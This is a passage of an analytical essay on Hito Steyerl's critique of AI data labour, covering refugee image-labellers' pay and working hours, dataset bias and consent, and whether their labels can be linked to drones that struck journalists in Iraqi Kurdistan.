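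Steyerl has since dropped her older theme of "artificial stupidity". When Afonso Dias Ramos asked her in an interview for the magazine Electra whether it was still a good name for AI, she said "Not anymore," because language models were now very competent and could write on her behalf. This doesn't weaken her argument about labour, since people can be underpaid for building something that works very well.

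### Why she distrusts more diverse data

Critics of biased AI often recommend more varied training data, such as adding pictures of green apples to a collection that has only red ones. Steyerl objects that somebody then has to collect and label them. According to ArtReview's *Hito Steyerl's 'Medium Hot'*, she resists such proposals because they would mean more labour for microworkers and more of what she calls data theft.

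Steyerl's example, according to Harrison, is her own face, which was in MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of celebrity photographs. That collection contributed to another, Racial Faces in the Wild, which researchers used to reduce racial bias in facial recognition. In Harrison's view, this mainly improved police surveillance. People who had never agreed to take part thus helped make the software better at recognising others who might not want to be recognised.

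This is a strong objection to facial recognition by the police, but a weaker one to software that detects pedestrians. If a car is worse at detecting people in wheelchairs, they are the ones harmed by leaving the data as it is. A developer could also ask for consent and pay properly for the extra pictures and labels. More work for microworkers is bad only under their current terms.

Developers can also reduce bias by removing data. In 2019 Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen put a model trained on ImageNet online and let people upload portraits. It labelled some people "slut" or "Jihadist". ImageNet's researchers responded by deleting more than half of the 1.2 million photographs in its "people" category. Harrison doubts that the deletion did much good, because other models had already been trained on the old version.

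### Renting one's own work

Labellers agree to a task and receive a little money for it, whereas artists whose pictures end up in a training collection usually agree to nothing, receive nothing, and may then have to pay for the result. Steyerl told Greven in 2024 that no earlier technology had absorbed thousands of years of art history and sold it back to authors who got nothing for their copyright. She is happy for colleagues to steal her work, as long as they are not a corporation.

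Short reports in *Visual slop* that Steyerl extends the prediction in *Medium Hot* to web designers and people in public relations, who may have to stay competitive by renting AI services built from their own work. Katya has been through most of this sequence, since a model took over her kind of writing and her next employer paid her to improve a model.

### Movements, commons and a smaller model

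Steyerl puts most of her hope in politics. She told Bauman, in *Hito Steyerl on How It Uses Us* (2025), that companies will not share the gains from AI voluntarily and that social movements will have to make them. She takes this argument from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who base it on the history of earlier technologies. In *Medium Hot*, she also praises the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike.

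Short finds other proposals in the book, including data commons, in which people would own and manage their data jointly, and taxes on AI firms. The book acknowledges that the members of a commons would still have to decide how to divide the royalties. Steyerl also favours publicly owned models. She told Perry Shimon of the magazine Autre that these would bring problems, "but at least they will be new". When Shimon suggested Wikipedia as an example to follow, she warned that paid bots and nationalists were active on it.

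Her other proposal is to build smaller systems, as she did with Lossy, an image generator she developed with her colleague Völker Möllenhoff. Most of its openly licensed pictures come from a collection that the artists Mat Dryhurst and Holly Herndon put together for an earlier project. Steyerl told Schirn in June 2026 that simple design changes save up to 75 per cent of the energy for training and two thirds of the energy for generating images. She concludes that much of the industry's scale comes from economic pressure rather than technical need.

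She did not say which system she compared Lossy with or whether Lossy's pictures are as good, and she had not yet decided how to train the full-size version. She expects it to be abstract and weird, so it may never do the same job as a commercial generator. *Modest, artistic, and radical solutions to the environmental impact* (Marks, MacCormack and Li, 2026) also considers smaller models and less precise hardware as ways to save electricity.

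Lossy deals with energy and the taking of data, but it does little for labellers and does not raise the pay of those in refugee camps. It shows that an artist can build an image generator without scraping everybody's pictures. This fits how Steyerl described her approach in a quote taz published in November 2026, as working from the inside, with things against things.

ArtReview's critic complains that *Medium Hot* endorses collective organising but otherwise offers little against the spread of AI. Harrison similarly thinks Steyerl is too content to leave a record for future historians. Elephant, by contrast, calls the book "both a polemic and a user's guide". Short's review lists proposals that show ArtReview exaggerates, but Steyerl only sketches most of them and doesn't explain who would run a data commons or how a tax would reach the workers.

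Organising is also the most direct remedy for labellers. Casilli describes well-organised unions and associations of data workers in Kenya, but progress elsewhere has been slow. A French court ruled that Click and Walk, a company with more than 200,000 microworkers, had to register them as employees, but the country's highest court for such cases then overturned the ruling.

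## Refugee labellers and drones: what the evidence supports

Organising is riskier for people whose right to stay in a country depends on their job. In *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories*, Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who has interviewed about 100 data workers, told Dachwitz about a content moderator in Essen who suffered retaliation after testifying in the German parliament. Many migrants in such jobs could also lose their visas if they were dismissed.

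Steyerl thinks the AI industry profits from this kind of insecurity. In 2026 she told Schirn that capital depends on the gap between what it pays and what it charges, so it has to find or create such gaps. In AI, by her account, the gap is between unstable human lives and very abstract financial instruments. She did not work through an example with labellers, but a refugee who cannot get a local job, for instance, may label a picture for a price that a settled worker would refuse. The client pays that price, while investors value the client by what its software might earn worldwide. Companies can get cheap labels by hiring where a war has left people with few other ways to earn money, without having started the war themselves.

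The example Steyerl did give is about land. Investors have announced a 50-billion-dollar data centre in Topusko, Croatia, an area that she says fascists of different kinds ethnically cleansed twice in the last century. War and depopulation have left it poor, with plenty of forest and clean water. She also thinks the project may be a scheme to talk up an investment and then sell it.

Steyerl told Yalcinkaya that big Western companies use Ukraine as a "low-regulation zone" for research and development, and that drones rely on visual recognition tools that surveillance states developed in the 2010s. Evidence that companies test drones in Ukraine would not show that refugees had helped to build them, because a company could test a drone there that was built with labels drawn by well-paid staff in California.

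### The case for refugee microwork

Steyerl remembers the World Bank promoting microwork during the pandemic, but the Bank had started doing so years earlier. Its *Feasibility Study Microwork for the Palestinian Territories* (2013) assessed microwork as a source of jobs for young people and women. Announcing the results, the World Bank (2013) wrote that the digital economy could "leap geographic obstacles", an attractive idea for people who cannot easily travel to work. The Bank hoped to help provide 55,000 part-time jobs in five years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *World Bank to hold project in West Bank, Gaza*. Its blog post *Will Palestinian youth and women embrace microwork jobs and income* explained that pay would start at a few US cents per task.

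S4YE's *The Power of E-Work* (2020) describes a much smaller project from the pandemic period, with training and job support for 750 young people in Gaza, half of them women. In the full text, the World Bank listed a lack of technical skills, awareness and training among the obstacles to online freelancing. So Steyerl is right that the Bank promoted this kind of work, especially for Palestinians, but these documents do not show that the Bank paid for any labelling in Iraqi Kurdistan.

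The plan drew criticism from the start. openDemocracy objected to making people's survival depend on an unaccountable algorithm. It also rejected the claim that online work overcomes geography, citing an Oxford Internet Institute study of 60,000 transactions on the freelancing platform Upwork, in which workers in India and the Philippines sold tasks to buyers in the United States, Australia and Britain. *The Refugee Camp as Labo(u)ratory*, a doctoral project at TU Dresden, adds that online work can be sent anywhere while the refugees who do it remain confined by the rules of the camp.

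The best argument for these programmes comes from a worker who also criticises them. Roukaya al-Hammada, a Syrian refugee with medical training, has labelled data in Lebanon since 2022. She calls the opportunity "extremely valuable" in *If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks* (al-Hammada, 2024), because Lebanon restricts refugees' employment and even those with degrees struggle to find a job. Many of her colleagues were dissatisfied with their pay, and the work was irregular. They could not simply switch to one of the big platforms, because Lebanese rules prevent refugees from having bank accounts.

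Steyerl's gap is easy to see here, but the Lebanese government helped create it. When the law bars workers from other jobs, their employer can offer poor terms with less risk of losing them to competitors.

### Three euros an hour, for how many hours?

Al-Hammada works for Humans in the Loop, a social enterprise based in Bulgaria that hires people affected by conflict to label images. According to Humans in the Loop's *Our first foreign location*, it also ran eight annotation projects in Iraq in 2019 with WorkWell, a charity programme, and the workers, in Erbil, Duhok, Sulaymaniyah and Mosul, earned €15,000 in total.

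The hourly rate looks good. In Humans in the Loop's *Impact report 2019* (2019), the company gives Iraq's minimum wage as €0.81 an hour and its own minimum as €3. It pays by the image, but sets the price so that a worker should reach that rate. It had 72 annotators in Iraq that year, of whom 35 per cent were refugees. Dividing the total by the number of workers gives their average income:

€15,000 / 72 = about €208

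At €3 an hour, that is about 69 hours of work. The first project began in May, so the average worker had fewer than nine paid hours a month for the rest of the year. The company's target was 40 hours a month for at least six months. The company also reports that workers in Iraq took part in two projects on average, apparently earning about €110 from each, which gives nearly the same income.

So too few hours was a bigger problem for these workers than low hourly pay. The company's researchers interviewed 18 annotators in several countries, and 83 per cent said they were looking for other jobs because annotation was so unstable. Some clients changed their instructions halfway through a project, so annotators had to redo finished work. Other annotators lost work in power cuts.

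One of the annotators, Shyar Qader, had left Aleppo as a boy and was living in a refugee camp in Iraq. He worked on four projects and used the money to open a phone repair shop in the camp with a partner. In comments that WorkWell emailed to AFP, quoted in The News International's *Digital lifeline for refugees in Bulgaria*, he said the work wasn't tiring and that he could do it anywhere. He was still his family's only breadwinner and looking for more online work. By the time of Humans in the Loop's *Impact Report 2021* (2021), the company had only one project in Iraq, with 18 people.

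These figures come from the employer and may not apply to the people Steyerl met. None of the accounts of *Mechanical Kurds* cited here links its workers to Humans in the Loop or gives their wages, though FAD Magazine's reviewer calls them underpaid.

In other countries the hourly rate itself is very low. Miceli told Dachwitz in 2024 that data workers earned as little as $2 an hour in Kenya and $1.70 in Argentina. Some had not sought psychological or legal help because they had been told it would break their confidentiality agreements.

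### Pictures that looked like home

Displaced people may also know the places in the pictures. In *Medium Hot*, Steyerl cites a research project about Syrian workers in Germany who had to review images of their destroyed home towns for social media. The images were "too violent for social media consumers, but not for the region's inhabitants", she writes in a passage that Short quotes. Short attributes the destruction to an earthquake, whereas Steyerl writes of people expelled by war. Both may be right, since a major earthquake hit northern Syria in 2023, after more than a decade of war.

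These people were moderators, who decide what other users may see, so their case provides no evidence about drones. It does support Steyerl's point about displacement, because the war drove them to Germany, where their job was to look at the ruins of the places they had left. The quoted passage does not show whether their employer chose them because they were Syrian.

Miceli's own fieldwork comes closer to the story in Steyerl's film. In *‘I hope this isn’t for weapons’* (2024), she describes meeting Fatma, a 21-year-old from Aleppo, in Sofia in June 2019. A labelling company had recruited Fatma in a refugee camp. She was labelling satellite images by semantic segmentation, which means assigning every pixel to a category instead of drawing boxes around objects. She had to separate trees from bushes, and cars from people, roads and buildings.

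Miceli asked whether the pictures could be of Syria. Fatma thought the architecture and vehicles looked familiar, then whispered, "I hope this isn't for weapons."

Fatma's manager told Miceli that the company refused requests related to warfare and that this client, a central European firm, made autonomous piloting systems for air transport. According to the client's website, the firm did make these systems, but the technology was also used in drones, including for surveillance. Miceli concluded that neither she nor Fatma could be certain what the labels were for.

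She was less careful when she spoke to Dachwitz a few months later. Apparently referring to the same case, she said that refugees had labelled satellite images "to be used for surveillance drones". The website showed only that the client's technology had this use among others. It is not surprising that people writing short texts about an artwork also drop this qualification, since a researcher who was in the room did so.

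### Four claims about the labels and the drones

The museums and Steyerl make four different claims, and each would need its own proof.

| Source | Claim | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Jeu de Paume | The labels help to train driverless cars and drones that could be used against Kurds | A dataset with these labels in it, and a drone maker that used it |
| MAK | The workers processed military camera footage | A named client, a contract or a surviving task that shows where the pictures came from |
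| Steyerl | The machine vision they helped to develop was installed in drones that shot at people in the same region | A named model trained on their labels, and a named drone that carried it there |
| MACRO | The same workers became targets of automated drones | A named worker whom such a drone attacked |

None of these sources names a client, dataset, model or weapon.

Jeu de Paume states as fact that the labels help to train drones, and its "could" applies only to the use of drones against Kurds. The labels could technically help even if all the pictures came from street level. Drones film people from above, so a model trained only on street photographs would probably perform badly in the air. But developers often start with a model already trained on ordinary pictures and then train it further on a smaller number of aerial ones, so a box drawn around a pedestrian in a street could contribute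 a little to a drone. The same is true of almost any labelled photograph, so this possibility is weak evidence about these particular workers.

MAK's claim is more specific, but the museum's two press releases differ. The German version says the twelve refugees came from Syria (MAK, 2025), as do MACRO and LBBW, so "from Iraq" in the English version looks like a mistake. The German text also refers to "military image material", which is broader than camera footage. Reviewers' descriptions of the tasks suggest that at least some of the work was civilian. Even proof that the pictures were military would not establish what the labels were used for, since an army can use machine vision for tasks such as sorting spare parts. Civilian pictures would not rule out a military use either, because a weapons maker can buy pictures of ordinary traffic.

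Steyerl's statement to Schirn could mean two things. If "the machine vision they helped develop" refers to the technology in general, which huge numbers of labellers have contributed to, some of it plausibly ended up in drones, but the workers in the camp are no more closely connected to those drones than the people who labelled ImageNet. If she means a particular system trained on these workers' labels, the connection is close and terrible, and she would need to provide evidence for it. Her phrase "among many other things" fits the general meaning better, but the film's story depends on the particular one.

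MACRO makes the strongest claim and has the least support for it, since none of the accounts cited here mentions a labeller who was attacked. MACRO's curator may have meant only that the workers belong to a population living under drone attack, which is a reasonable description but a much weaker claim. Two other publications also go beyond what Steyerl told Schirn, and neither gives a source. UTS published an article in which the refugees annotate data "for the warfare systems that monitor them", and ArtAsiaPacific describes them as working for companies "developing AI-driven military weaponry".

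No public record shows that these workers' labels were used in any drone that fired in Kurdistan, so the link is unproven for now. It could still exist, since confidentiality agreements and chains of contractors would hide such a record, and Steyerl may know more than she has said in interviews. But secrecy isn't evidence that the labels reached a weapon.

### The strikes on journalists

Drone killings of journalists in Iraqi Kurdistan are much better documented. On 23 August 2024, a strike hit an unmarked car near the village of Goptapa in Sulaymaniyah province, killing Gulistan Tara, a 40-year-old journalist from Turkey, and Hero Bahadin, a 27-year-old Iraqi video editor. Their colleague Rebin Bakir survived with broken legs and hands, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *2 journalists killed, 1 injured in drone strike in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2024). All three worked for Chatr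 Multimedia Production Company, whose television channels receive funding from the PKK. The company's director said they were on a reporting trip and had nothing to do with military activity.

Turkey's defence ministry told AFP that it was "not the Turkish army" that carried out the strike, according to The News International's *Two journalists killed in Iraq drone strike*. But Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu, quoted an intelligence source as saying that the country's intelligence agency had "neutralized" a senior PKK terrorist, whom it called Gulistan Tekik. The source accused her of propaganda, disinformation and recruitment. The two statements are compatible, because the intelligence agency is not part of the army. CPJ writes in *Gulistan Tara* that it found no evidence for the accusation. It reviewed examples of her work and spoke to four friends, who said she had been a journalist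 since 2011.

The Kurdish authorities in Iraq disagreed about who had been killed. The region's counter-terrorism service said the dead were a senior PKK member, a driver and a guard, while the deputy prime minister, Qubad Talabani, said two of the victims were journalists, according to a Reuters report in Duvar English's *Turkish drone strike kills three people in northern Iraq*. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, lists two journalists killed and six civilians injured.

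The PKK's funding of the channels helps to explain why one official regarded the same people as reporters and another regarded them as fighters. Turkey, the United States and the European Union all classify the PKK as a terrorist organisation. Under the laws of war, however, journalists are civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and making propaganda does not normally count as taking a direct part.

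Six weeks earlier, a suspected Turkish strike in Sinjar had hit a car carrying a crew from the broadcaster Çira TV. The reporter Murad Mirza died three days later, and another reporter and the driver were injured, according to CPJ's *Murad Mirza*. Reporters Without Borders counted three media workers killed in two months and called Iraqi Kurdistan one of the world's most dangerous areas for reporters, as quoted in Middle East Eye. In January 2025 another suspected Turkish strike killed Aziz Koyluoglu, the director of the news site RojNews, and three other people, according to CPJ's *Aziz Koyluoglu*. CPJ describes RojNews as close to the PKK.

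These records support Steyerl's remark about the targeted killing of journalists in the region. In Tara's case, Turkish state media reported that the strike targeted her, though they did not accept that she was a journalist. The records do not identify the man in the film. Lloyd and the other reviewers give neither his name nor the date of the attack he survived.

CPJ's reports on Tara's death also do not mention what type of drone hit the car or whether software helped to choose the car as a target. An operator can fly an armed drone and pick a target by watching live video, without any machine vision, so even a complete record of these strikes would leave the question about the labels open.

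### If the labels only went into cars

If every box the workers drew ended up in software for cars and shops, *Mechanical Kurds* would lose its cruellest irony, that people helped build the machines that threaten them. The strike on the journalist would be just as serious, but the labelling would have played no part in it. The film would then rely on comparison alone, like Steyerl's 2016 installation.

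Her objection to secrecy would still hold. Nobody told the workers what the labels were for, so they had no chance to refuse a purpose they found wrong. This wrongs them even if the purpose turns out to be harmless, just as a doctor wrongs a patient by testing a drug on them without asking, even if the drug works. Fatma was distressed by the mere possibility that her labels had gone into a weapon.

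A labelling company can reduce this problem by refusing military clients. Fatma's employer already did that, but its client made systems for both civil aviation and drones, so the policy was not enough. Workers would also need to know what else the client sells, and the contract would have to limit how the client could use the labels.

The argument about pay does not depend on drones either. People who defend refugee microwork compare €3 an hour with the Iraqi minimum wage of €0.81, or with having no job at all. Miceli rejects this kind of comparison. She told Dachwitz that people should ask why companies with billions in revenue don't pay more, instead of whether $2 an hour is a lot in Kenya or Venezuela.

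A job can leave a refugee better off and still be unfair, because the client could afford more and the refugee is in no position to bargain. But a higher rate per image would have done little for the annotators in Iraq who had nine hours of work a month. They needed regular work, which a client could promise in a contract. In Lebanon, the government could also let refugees open bank accounts and take other jobs, so that they could afford to turn down a bad offer.
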